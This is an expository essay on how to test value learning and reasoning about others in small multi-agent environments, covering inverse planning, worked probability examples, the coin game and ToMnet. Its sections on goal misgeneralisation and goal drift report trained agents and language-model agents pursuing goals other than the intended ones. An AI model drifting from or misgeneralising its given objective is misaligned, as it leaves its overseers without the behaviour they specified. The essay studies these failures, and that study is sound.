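# Value learning and meta-reasoning in small multi-agent environments: what an empirical framework could measure

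## Value learning and meta-reasoning among several agents

Value learning is trying to infer an agent's objective from evidence such as its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a short program that moves a dot around a grid, and its objective is whatever its behaviour serves to achieve. Meta-reasoning is reasoning about reasoning, either by choosing how much to compute oneself or by estimating how much another agent computes. The two are connected when several agents share an environment, because each agent may benefit from knowing the others' objectives, but inferring them takes computation it could use for something else.

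Outside the laboratory such inferences are hard to check. Someone who concludes from a colleague's lunches that the colleague dislikes fish can ask, but people forget, flatter and change their minds. In a small simulated environment the experimenter writes the rules and also writes each agent's objective, so a right answer exists and the experimenter knows it. The question is then fairly narrow. If one agent watches another in such a world, can the experimenter tell whether it has worked out what the other wants? ("Wants" is shorthand for having an objective, and implies nothing about feelings.)

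*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) includes a preregistered experiment in which participants watched an agent's first action on a set of building blocks and then judged which of two finished structures the agent intended. A computer model's judgements agreed with the participants' on which structure was more likely and how strongly to favour it. This comparison measures the model's agreement with people, but an experimenter who wrote the agent's objective can also check whether a judgement is correct. Many artificial observers only act and never report a judgement, which makes it harder to tell what they have inferred. For example, one that steers around another agent may have inferred where the other is heading, or it may have learned in training to keep left.

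### Policies, rewards and games

The usual formal setting is the Markov game, in which several agents act at each step. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each of N agents, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent also has its own reward function, which defines how good outcomes are for that agent by assigning a number to each state and action. This number can depend on what the other agents do. For example, a bush is worth nothing to an agent if a rival has just stripped it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and each agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

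An observer who sees enough of an agent's actions can estimate its policy. Value learning tries to infer the reward function behind that policy, which matters when the environment changes. If an agent has been walking to a bush and somebody moves the bush across the field, a copy of the old policy would still lead to the old spot, but an observer who knows why the agent was walking there can work out where it will go now.

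"Value" means different things in reinforcement learning and value learning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour by trial and reward, a value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a given state onwards. The agent learns to estimate these totals from its own rewards, which it can observe. In value learning, an observer (the agent or algorithm that does the inferring) tries to recover the rule that generates the rewards of a target (the agent whose objective is in question), usually without seeing any of those rewards. The two quantities can also be hard to separate in practice. Yu and colleagues fit a function to the behaviour of expert agents, and they have to include one part to estimate the reward and another to account for the value function, which would otherwise distort the reward estimate.

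Any inference from behaviour to objective also needs an assumption about mistakes. Suppose the observer assumes that the target always takes the best action. Then a single slip has probability zero under the true objective, and the observer will rule that objective out for good. The common remedy is Boltzmann choice, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(beta times its value):

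P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value to the agent of taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. When beta is 0, the agent chooses at random. A larger beta means fewer mistakes, and as beta grows without limit, the agent always picks the best action. At beta = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule with a minus sign, because it scores plans by cost rather than value, and then inverts the rule to infer the agent's goal and beliefs from its actions. Inferring beliefs as well as the goal is sensible, because an agent that walks away from food may not know the food is there.

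Theory of mind is the wider ability to attribute beliefs, goals and preferences to others and to use them to predict or respond to behaviour. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya et al., 2025) gives a small example with two agents that must avoid a collision. The agent with theory of mind uses the other agent's preferences to predict that agent's moves, and its own preferences to evaluate its own moves. Its planning tree contains four routes around the other agent, and it selects one. Theory of mind in this sense does not require value learning, since a designer could supply the other agent's preferences in advance, whereas an experiment on value learning has to withhold them.

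### The forager example

A very small invented case is enough to show most of the difficulties. Its figures are arithmetic and come from no experiment. Agent B, the target, is looking for food. Apples are 1 step away and berries are 3 steps away, and each step costs 1. Agent A, the observer, knows the distances and the cost of a step but not how much B likes each food. A considers two hypotheses. Under "no preference" both foods are worth 4 to B. Under "prefers berries" apples are worth 4 and berries 8. Subtracting the cost of the walk gives the net value of each trip:

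| Hypothesis | Apples | Berries |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Prefers berries | 4 − 1 = 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

B chooses once between the two trips, using the Boltzmann rule with beta equal to 1. Before B moves, A considers the hypotheses equally likely. The trip to the apples is better under the first hypothesis and the trip to the berries is better under the second, so B's choice is evidence about its objective. It is not proof, because B sometimes takes the worse trip under either hypothesis. Bayes' rule determines how much A should change its beliefs.

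The walk provides much of the evidence in this example. Inverse planning infers an objective by asking which objectives would have made a planning agent act as observed. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) states the principle behind it: when somebody takes a difficult route, the goal presumably justified the effort. In one of the paper's studies, which also use food, 237 participants had to infer both how much a person desired the food and how much physical effort it took to get. A's task is easier because it already knows the effort and has to infer only the desire.

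The same paper gives a reason to add other agents to B's field. The stories described two people who could share food, for instance by cutting a burrito in half or by biting straight into the other's. Participants drew different conclusions about desire and cost depending on how close the two people were. Behaviour near others is partly a response to them, so some versions of the forager example include a rival, C, who is after the same food. If C stands next to the berries, B may settle for apples even if it prefers berries.

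### Two senses of meta-reasoning

Meta-reasoning in the first sense is reasoning about one's own computation. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes it as an algorithm that selects a reasoning algorithm, with a measure of success that includes the reward the reasoning earns and the time and energy it uses. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to work by Russell and Wefald in 1991 and gives it a stopping rule. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value after subtracting the resources it uses, and acts once no computation has a positive net value. Computation is valuable only if it improves decisions. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that even information about which decision is best can be useless if it would not change what the agent does.

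The idea now has a practical use in language-model agents that have a computation budget for a task. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes deciding what work to do next an explicit part of such an agent. Across four benchmarks and three models, the agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. The benchmarks measure how well the agent does its own task, not whether it can judge how hard another agent has been thinking.

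To learn why B went to the apples, A must judge how much B thought about the trip, which is meta-reasoning in the second sense. Suppose that B prefers berries but looks only one step ahead. It finds apples within reach but no berries, so it takes the apples. If A assumes that B weighed both trips, it will wrongly count the choice as evidence that B has no preference. A poor choice may reflect an unusual objective or little thought, and A cannot tell which from a single trip.

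The problem extends beyond this example. *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (Evans et al., 2015) models agents with several such limits, including greedy or short-sighted planning and procrastination. According to a summary from the Future of Life Institute, the paper shows that algorithms which assume an optimal agent draw mistaken conclusions in these scenarios. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) makes the more general point that people's behaviour does not always reflect their values.

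The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, the description of a grant to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, covers both senses in one project. An AI system that reasons better than people must allow for human limits when it infers what people want. For example, the fact that nobody has yet cured cancer is not evidence that people do not care about curing it. The system also has to balance its own deliberation against the need to act quickly.

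The two senses are also connected because B may have chosen how much to think, and an experimenter could use this. If B stops thinking when more thought isn't worth the effort, A can expect B to choose more carefully when the stakes are higher, and can give those choices more weight. But if A can assume any amount of thought behind each choice, it can make any theory of B's values fit B's behavior. For example, A could keep believing that B loves berries after B has gone to the apples a hundred times, by assuming that B was distracted each time. A therefore needs separate evidence of how much B thinks, or at least a constraint on it that holds across many choices.

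### The camp team, the library and the grant

Two projects on value learning among several agents date from 2018. The smaller was by "Value Learning in Games", a team at the second AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people new to the field work on a research problem in small groups. The camp met in Prague from 4 to 14 October, after seven weeks of online preparation. The team's members were Stanislav Böhm, Tomáš Gavenčiak, Torben Swoboda and Mikhail Yagudin. It produced a blog post, shared as an online document, and does not appear to have published a paper.

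In the same period, Gavenčiak developed *Game Gym* (package name gamegym), a Python library of games and game-theoretic algorithms, and Yagudin kept a copy of an early version. One of the library's stated purposes is "to be a base for robust value learning experiments". The library overlaps with the camp project in people, purpose and dates, although its description does not mention the camp. An early release lists a "naive" value learning routine. A later one, whose installation notes refer to December 2018, drops the word "naive" and specifies values that are linear in known features. This means the features of an outcome that may matter are given in advance, and the program only has to find a weight for each.

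The rest of the library is mostly about playing games well. It includes a method for computing approximate equilibria and a measure of exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to a given strategy. The games include rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma, one-card poker and Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. These parts are useful for an experiment on value learning, but none of the listed algorithms measures how closely an inferred objective matches the true one. Version 0.2.0, the latest release, still includes a call for ideas and contributors.

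*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced ten grants from the Future of Life Institute on 25 July 2018. One of them, for 100,000 dollars, went to Stefano Ermon of Stanford University for work on inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour that the observer assumes to be optimal or nearly so. (The institute posted its web page for the grant, *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in 2023.) Ermon proposed to extend the technique to settings with several agents. He aimed to imitate observed interactions, recover rewards that explain strategic behaviour, make the methods interpretable, and handle irrational agents.

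Ermon's group published on the first two aims, though the link to the grant is uncertain. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained policies to imitate several experts at once. Their paper appeared in the month of the announcement, so the grant is very unlikely to have paid for it. The method also does not achieve value learning. For each agent, it trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the imitation. When the imitation is perfect, the classifier can do no better than chance, so no reward function can be recovered from it. A year later, Yu and colleagues changed the form of the classifier so that it yields a reward estimate at the end of training. Their acknowledgments list several funders, but not the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* lists the programme as completed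 and reprints the proposal abstracts, without results.

The 2019 experiments by Yu and colleagues come close to addressing the opening question. They wrote the rewards for their simulated tasks themselves, so they could compare the recovered rewards with the true ones. In a competitive task, one agent tried to reach a landmark while an adversary, which was not told the landmark, tried to infer it from the agent's movements and block the way. The recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.694 with the true ones, compared with 0.445 for the earlier imitation method. But the observer in this test is the learning algorithm, which studies recordings of both players from outside the game. The adversary is a more interesting observer because it has to infer the other agent's objective while playing. The experiment measures how well the adversary plays but does not test what it has inferred.

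Neither effort led to a standard framework. Research on the separate parts has continued, with *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) both developing the theory of learning from several agents at once. Experimenters still tend to build their own environments and choose their own measures, pairing building blocks with human judgements, simulated landmarks with correlations, or a near-collision with a planning tree. Nobody can yet compare results across these experiments to tell which observer understood its target better.

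## Building a small environment with agents whose objectives are known

The experimenter first has to choose the number of agents, the states and actions, what each agent sees, whose interests conflict, and how the agents get their objectives. These choices determine what an observer could learn and whether anyone could check it.

A state records everything that can change. In the forager example, it could contain the positions of A, B and C and the food still on the bushes. B made a single choice between two trips, but the experimenter could instead let it move one step at a time. A would then get evidence at every step, including any change of direction, and B would have to plan. However, there would be more states, which would make the best behaviour harder to compute.

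What the agents can see matters as much as their objectives. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, showed a language model the whole grid it had to cross, so that poor memory or uncertainty about the surroundings could not explain a bad move. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an 11-by-11 window around itself and hides some of the rules, so an observer there has to work out what the target agent has seen as well as what it wants.

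Hiding the other agents' rewards does not force an agent to infer them. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent sees what happens to the others but not their rewards, so it learns a model of its own reward and uses that model to estimate theirs. The agents learned to cooperate in all three environments, including settings where independent learners failed. An agent like this would value B's berries by the reward it gets from berries itself, so cooperation is weak evidence that one agent has inferred another's objective.

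If all the agents on a team work for one reward that they all know, they have only each other's habits left to infer. A cooperative test of value learning therefore has to hide part of the shared reward from each agent. In a competitive test, the observed agent may gain by misleading the observer, which changes what its behaviour reveals.

The number of cases to test grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can observe every other, n agents form n(n − 1) observer-target pairs, which is 2 pairs for two agents, 6 for three, 20 for five and 90 for ten. The number of possible combinations of objectives grows faster. If each agent has one of three objectives, five agents have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and ten have 59,049. These combinations matter because how one agent behaves near another may depend on both agents' objectives. Two agents are enough to test whether one can infer the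 other's objective, and a third is worth adding only to test how a rival affects that inference.

Finally, the experimenter should draw B's objective afresh in each episode, independently of the layout. If B preferred berries in every episode, A could learn that in training and never need to watch B. If the objective depended on the layout, B's starting square could reveal it. The number of possible objectives also sets the score A would get by guessing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a larger set. In addition to the task reward, one player gets a hidden reward function built from a few features, such as handling certain objects or delivering a soup. The paper proves that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward function can account for it. This helps an experimenter who needs varied targets, but it makes the objective harder for an observer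 to infer from the policy.

### What each kind of environment isolates

Four kinds of environment recur in this research.

| Environment | What it isolates | Is optimal play computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, such as the prisoner's dilemma | A single choice, with no movement | Yes, from the payoff table |
| Gridworld | The route and effort an agent spends on a goal | Usually, if the grid is small and fully visible |
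| Kitchen, such as Overcooked | How partners divide the work | Only approximately |
| Social dilemma, such as Clean Up | Conflict between an agent's own reward and the group's | Rarely |

A matrix game is a table of payoffs from which each player picks a row or a column. Players don't move through a space, so movement errors cannot obscure their objectives. But a choice between two actions carries at most one bit of information, so the observer needs many rounds. Gridworlds provide more evidence per episode because each step the target takes reveals something. *Available games*, the catalogue for the game research library OpenSpiel, lists both kinds of environment. Its entries include a pathfinding game for one to ten players and a bargaining game with hidden valuations.

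In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and earn points for delivering dishes. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, includes this game, a grid game about collecting food, and the card game Hanabi. For some hand-written partners in the food game, the best possible response is known exactly because a programmer can write the ideal teammate. The maximum score in Overcooked isn't known, so the library estimates it by training agents against each partner and taking the best result. *JaxAHT* reports that training from scratch often underestimates what is possible, so an agent that seems close to optimal in Overcooked may still be some way from it.

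Social dilemmas are even harder. Guo and colleagues use a standard definition, in which each agent does better when all cooperate than when all defect or when others exploit its cooperation. But an agent does better by defecting when few others cooperate, when many do, or in both cases. Their two games come from Melting Pot, a suite of social games from DeepMind. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the shared river is clean enough, and only apples earn reward. In Commons Harvest, eaten apples grow back only while others remain nearby. An agent that never cleans the river may give no weight to the group's reward, or it may expect another agent to clean it.

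The suites released in 2025 and 2026 have mostly made such environments faster and more varied. *SocialJax* (2025) adapts games from Melting Pot 2.0, and *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) puts self-interested agents with their own goals into a world resembling Minecraft. OpenSocialJax adds hidden rules. In its version of Clean Up, seven of the 16 ordered pairs of tools have a cleaning effect that the agents must discover by trial, which gives 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. Guo and colleagues tested teams of five copies of the same language model over five trials under the same rules. The agents made nearly all their discoveries in the first two trials, and this often raised their rewards. But learning the rules did not reliably lead them to cooperate. Fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in the harvest game every team eventually used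 up the apples.

These agents have to discover how the environment works. They all earn reward from apples under the same rules, so none has a private objective. An experimenter could add private objectives fairly easily. Apples in the harvest game come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, and for each colour the game assigns three levels of reward to the stages in one of six orders. If each agent had its own assignment, it would have one of 6⁵ = 7,776 possible objectives, and the experimenter would know which.

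### The coin game

The coin game was designed around private objectives. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place two agents on an 8-by-8 grid with twelve coins, four in each of three colours. At the start of an episode each agent receives a colour at random. It sees the whole grid and its own colour, but not its partner's, and the two cannot communicate. They take ten moves each, stepping in one of four directions or passing, and an agent collects a coin by stepping on it. At the end both receive the same reward:

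R = (coins of own colour)² + (coins of partner's colour)² − (coins of neither colour)²

Each bracket is the number of coins that the two agents collected between them. Three coins of each wanted colour and one of the unwanted colour give 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. The penalty is meant to stop agents from scoring well by picking up every coin within reach.

The largest possible reward is 16 + 16 = 32. Two agents could reach it without learning anything about each other if each collected all four coins of its own colour. Ten moves will often be too few for that, so an agent gains by also taking nearby coins of its partner's colour. It can learn which colour that is only by watching what its partner collects. The test therefore depends on the game being short, because with more moves the agents would have less need to infer anything.

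The experimenter can count the coins of each colour that an agent collects. Agents that knew their partner's true colour learned to collect equal numbers of the two wanted colours. Raileanu and colleagues' agent, which infers that colour by finding the one that would have made its own policy act as its partner did, collected clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the unwanted colour. Three comparison agents did not distinguish between those two colours, although two of them could predict the partner's next action about half the time.

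The inferring agent settled on the right colour, and kept to it until the end, in about 75% of episodes. The reward formula implies that the two agents' colours differ. If so, the inferring agent can rule out its own colour and guess correctly between the other two half the time, which makes 75% less impressive than it looks.

As an upper bound, Raileanu and colleagues used a trained network that receives the partner's true colour. It may also be possible to compute the exact optimum. With two agents on 64 squares and twelve coins, each present or gone, there are at most 64 × 64 × 2¹², or about 17 million, situations at each move. If both colours are known, a program could work backwards through the twenty moves to find the optimum for any given layout. When the players do not know each other's colours, the best move also depends on what each believes, which makes the calculation much harder.

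The same paper includes a door game that separates the roles. One player has to reach one of five goals, and the other must stand on a switch to open the door to that goal. The player at the switch has to infer where its partner is going, while the partner only needs to know its own goal.

Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the coin game in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* and trained a network to predict the players' actions from recordings, so the observer watches without playing. The Coin Game in *JaxMARL* (2023) is a different game, in which red and blue players gain 1 for any coin they take and lose 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour. These rewards are fixed, so the game tests cooperation and has no hidden preference to infer.

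### Three ways to make a target

An experimenter can compute a target's policy from a chosen reward, train the target by reinforcement learning, or give a language model a goal in its prompt. Only computing the policy guarantees that the behaviour serves the stated objective.

In the forager example, with beta equal to 1, B goes to the apples with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88 if it has no preference, and e³ / (e³ + e⁵) = 0.12 if it prefers berries. The experimenter therefore also knows how often B will make a mistake under each objective. The method needs an environment small enough to solve. With several agents it also needs an assumption about how the others behave, since B's best trip depends on where C is heading. Hand-written scripts, such as the JaxAHT partners that collect food in a fixed order, take less work but may not be based on a reward function. If they aren't, the experimenter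 knows exactly what the agent will do but hasn't defined its objective.

Reinforcement learning works in environments that are too large to solve, but the trained agent's objective is not necessarily the reward used in training.

Prompting a language model is the quickest way to give an agent an objective, including one that would be awkward to write as numbers, but whether the model pursues that objective has to be tested. Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with openly available weights, to reach a goal square, and compared its moves with a computed optimal policy. It made more mistakes on larger grids and among more obstacles, as expected of an agent with the right goal and limited skill. In another test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An observer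 watching those runs could reasonably infer that the agent had some liking for keys. That inference would be scored as wrong if the prompt were taken as the true objective, yet it might describe the behaviour better than the prompt does.

Agents can also drift from their prompted goals over time. *Technical Report* (2025), which tested language models trading in a simulated stock market, found that every agent drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal of maximising profit for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But several of them drifted when they had to continue from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This is a particular concern with several agents, because a target's prompt may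 include a record of what the others have done. Vague prompting was also part of the problem, as GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to the goal until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

### Goal misgeneralisation and altered layouts

A trained target can earn full reward in training while pursuing a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training, and so earns little of the intended reward. This requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards.

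Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys even when it already had more than it could use.

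More varied training helps but is not always enough. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly varied gridworlds still misgeneralised. Training that concentrated on layouts where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result was more robust, but did not always prevent misgeneralisation.

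An experimenter who trains B should therefore test it in altered layouts before anyone tries to infer its objective. Suppose the berries were always three steps to the east during training. B may have learned to seek berries or to walk three steps east, and A would see the same behaviour either way. Moving the bushes would show which one B learned.

In the new layout, B's choice could reflect distance rather than preference. If the experimenter swaps the bushes, so that the berries are 1 step away and the apples 3, a computed B with no preference would take the berries with probability 0.88 because they are closer. With both bushes at the same distance, the probability is 0.5 for a B with no preference and 0.98 for one that prefers berries. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why such a baseline matters. A trained agent reached the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline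 agent, which reached it in 55.50%. The trained agent was still running to the right and often met the coin on the way.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a good model for a thorough check. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were coherent, but they did not simply match the goals from the latest training. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, and agents trained on a second goal still favoured features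 of the first.

If a target fails the check, the experimenter can discard it or use its measured preferences as the right answer. But those preferences are inferred from behaviour, as are the results of Langosco and colleagues' formal test, which identifies the reward functions that would make the agent's path likely. An experiment that relies on either compares one inference with another. Computed policies avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to begin with them and use trained or prompted targets later.

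The altered layouts must also distinguish between the relevant objectives, because a target can pass one check and fail another. Arghal and colleagues found no significant change in their language model's performance when they mirrored or rotated the grid, yet the same model went after useless keys.

### Whether a toy reward is a value

One could object that a number attached to berries is not a value in the sense that people have values, even if the target's objective is guaranteed. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people value many things because of what they lead to. For example, someone may value a flu vaccination only because she values not having flu. A simple utility function can assign a number to each outcome, but it cannot represent that one matters because of the other. He proposes writing the value of an outcome as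 its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes.

To illustrate this with the forager example, suppose B values berries at 4 as food and staying healthy at 10. If eating berries raises B's chance of staying healthy from 0.5 to 0.9, the berries are worth another 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4, making 8 in total, which is the figure under "prefers berries". A could infer the 8 correctly and still be wrong about B once something else secured B's health, because the berries would then be worth only 4.

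This part of the objection is a reason to build better toy environments, since an experimenter can write such a structure into B. Meta-preferences, which are an agent's preferences about its own preferences, are more awkward. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Stuart Armstrong describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and has several partly contradictory preferences of different strengths. One of its meta-preferences is that only preferences involving the bins should matter, which removes its concern about objects on the conveyor belt. If a second robot works alongside it, what it prefers also depends on when somebody asks. Before sorting starts, it cares equally about both robots' sorting, but partway through it wants to catch up with the other robot first. Armstrong combines all these preferences into one utility function, but the result depends on the rules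 for combining them.

Charlie Steiner's *New year, new research agenda post* gives the example of a smoker whose behaviour may be easy to predict by assuming he wants cigarettes, but who would want anyone modelling him to treat the craving as an addiction, not a true preference. A method that fits his behaviour perfectly would miss this. Steiner thinks nobody could yet design a satisfactory value learner, even with unlimited computing power, because it is unclear what some of its parts should do.

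Toy environments are usually defended on the grounds that a method that fails on simple objectives, with the right answer available, can't be trusted to infer harder ones. This argument is convincing for methods that work from behaviour alone, but less so for methods that draw on knowledge of people. De Font-Reaulx, for example, is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger near one. He infers this from what people generally care about, such as their health. A method that relied on such knowledge might do well with people even if it did badly with randomly assigned coin colours.

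Success in a toy environment is weaker evidence than failure. If a method correctly infers B's taste for berries, that does not show whether it could infer the smoker's objective. Adding a smoker to the environment would not solve this problem, because the experimenter could not score the method's answers without first deciding whether the craving is part of the smoker's objective, a question Steiner leaves open.

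## Inferring an objective from observed actions

Once an experimenter has settled what counts as an objective, inferring one from behaviour is a problem in probability. Bayesian inverse planning solves it in four steps. The observer lists the candidate objectives and gives each a prior probability. For each candidate, it solves the planning problem that the target would face with that objective, which gives the value of every action in every state. It then uses the Boltzmann rule to turn those values into the probability of each action. Finally, it multiplies each candidate's prior by the probability of the actions it saw (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

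P(R | actions) = P(R) Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R) / Σ P(R′) Π P(aₜ | sₜ, R′)

Here R is a candidate reward function and aₜ is the action the target took in state sₜ. Each product runs over the observed steps, and the sum runs over all candidates R′. Chance events in the environment cancel out. For example, a gust of wind that blows B off its path is equally likely whatever B's objective is, so its probability is the same factor in the numerator and denominator.

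In the forager example, A has two candidates, and the previous section gave the probability that B goes to the apples under each. Suppose A sees B go to the apples, and later sees it make the same choice again:

| Objective | Prior | Probability of apples | Prior × likelihood | After one trip | After two trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Prefers berries | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

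Each trip to the apples multiplies the odds in favour of "no preference" by e² (about 7.4), so two trips take them from even to about 55 to 1. A trip to the berries divides the odds by the same amount, so one trip of each kind leaves A's odds unchanged.

The 0.98 figure depends on the two choices being independent. If B went to the apples twice because it had never noticed the berries, the second trip has the same cause as the first and adds much less evidence. Both figures also depend on A having the right value of beta, because B's choices would reveal almost nothing about its objective if B chose almost at random.

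A's probabilities also depend on which candidates it considers. Suppose A adds a third, "prefers apples", under which apples are worth 8 and berries 4. The trip to the apples is then worth 7 and the trip to the berries 1, so B goes to the apples with probability 0.998. If A starts with all three candidates equally likely, then after seeing one trip to the apples it gives "no preference" a probability of 0.44, "prefers apples" 0.50 and "prefers berries" 0.06. With only the first two candidates, the same trip put "no preference" at 0.88, but "prefers apples" is now more likely.

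### Reward weights that can take any value

Listing candidate objectives is awkward when the objective is a set of numbers. Suppose A knows that apples are worth 4 to B, but berries could be worth any amount w. A trip to the apples is then worth 3 and a trip to the berries is worth w − 3, so B goes to the berries with probability 1 / (1 + exp(6 − w)). If B does so on 7 trips out of 10, A can estimate w by setting this probability to 0.7, which gives w = 6 + ln(7/3), or about 6.85.

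*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) extends this idea to many weights and long sequences of actions. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as berries eaten or steps taken. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, solves the planning problem and predicts how much of each feature the target will collect on average. It raises the weight of any feature that the target collected more of than predicted, lowers the weight of any that it collected less of, and repeats until the predicted and observed amounts match.

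Many policies can produce the same averages, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose choices are most random. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) justifies this as the least biased explanation of the data. Choosing a more regular policy would mean assuming some habit that the target has not shown. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that this choice keeps the expected prediction error lowest if an adversary picks the true policy from all those that fit the data. For a single choice like B's, the highest-entropy policy is the Boltzmann rule.

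The original method has a flaw when the environment is random. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), it counts the environment's randomness as part of the policy's, so it can learn policies that head for wherever outcomes are least predictable. If a muddy patch could send B sliding in several directions, the model would predict that B seeks out the mud. A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the forager example.

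The early methods also relied on hand-picked features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) addressed this limit by using a neural network for the reward. In its basic form, the method still returns one best estimate with no measure of confidence. Seven trips out of 10 and 70 out of 100 both give w = 6.85, although the second is much stronger evidence. If B goes to the berries on all 10 trips, no finite weight fits best, because a larger w always brings the prediction closer to 100%. A prior over the weights would keep the estimate finite.

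### The cost of repeated planning

Both methods require a lot of computation because they solve the planning problem many times. Inverse planning solves it once for each candidate set of reward weights. With five weights and ten possible levels for each, there are 100,000 candidates. Adjusting the weights step by step avoids trying every candidate, but 200 adjustments still require solving 200 planning problems.

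Each of those problems can be large. In the coin game, the observer would have to do the exact calculation, with its roughly 17 million situations per move, for each of the two colours its partner could have. If the experimenter draws a new layout for every episode, the observer has to start again each time. Adding agents makes this worse because a target's best action can depend on the others' objectives, so the observer may have to plan for every combination of objectives.

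An observer can avoid some of this work by learning from examples in advance, or by replacing the planner with something cheaper.

### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) took the first approach, training a neural network, ToMnet, on the behaviour of many different agents so that it could predict a new agent's behaviour from a few episodes. One part of the network condenses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. A second part uses the current episode so far to describe the agent's current state of mind in the same way. A third part uses both descriptions to predict the agent's next action, which objects it will consume and which squares it will visit. Training compares these predictions with what the agent actually did.

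Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents that moved around 11-by-11 grids containing four objects. In one experiment, each agent had its own fixed reward for each object and planned its route exactly, so the true rewards were known. ToMnet saw at most ten of an agent's past moves, each from a different episode, and predicted about as well as a Bayesian method that inferred the reward. The researchers expect ToMnet to need more data than the Bayesian method when agents are noisy planners, as that method assumes, but to do better when they are not.

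Another experiment resembles the forager example. A fifth of the agents received a large penalty for each step and usually took whatever was closest. After watching an agent walk a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere on the grid. After watching an agent take a short path to a green object, it predicted that the agent would take something nearby. It had learned from other agents that a long walk is better evidence of preference than a short one.

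ToMnet also learned to allow for false beliefs. When an agent's favourite object moved while out of the agent's sight, the network predicted that the agent would still head for the old location. But to output beliefs directly, it needed training examples labelled with the agents' own reported beliefs.

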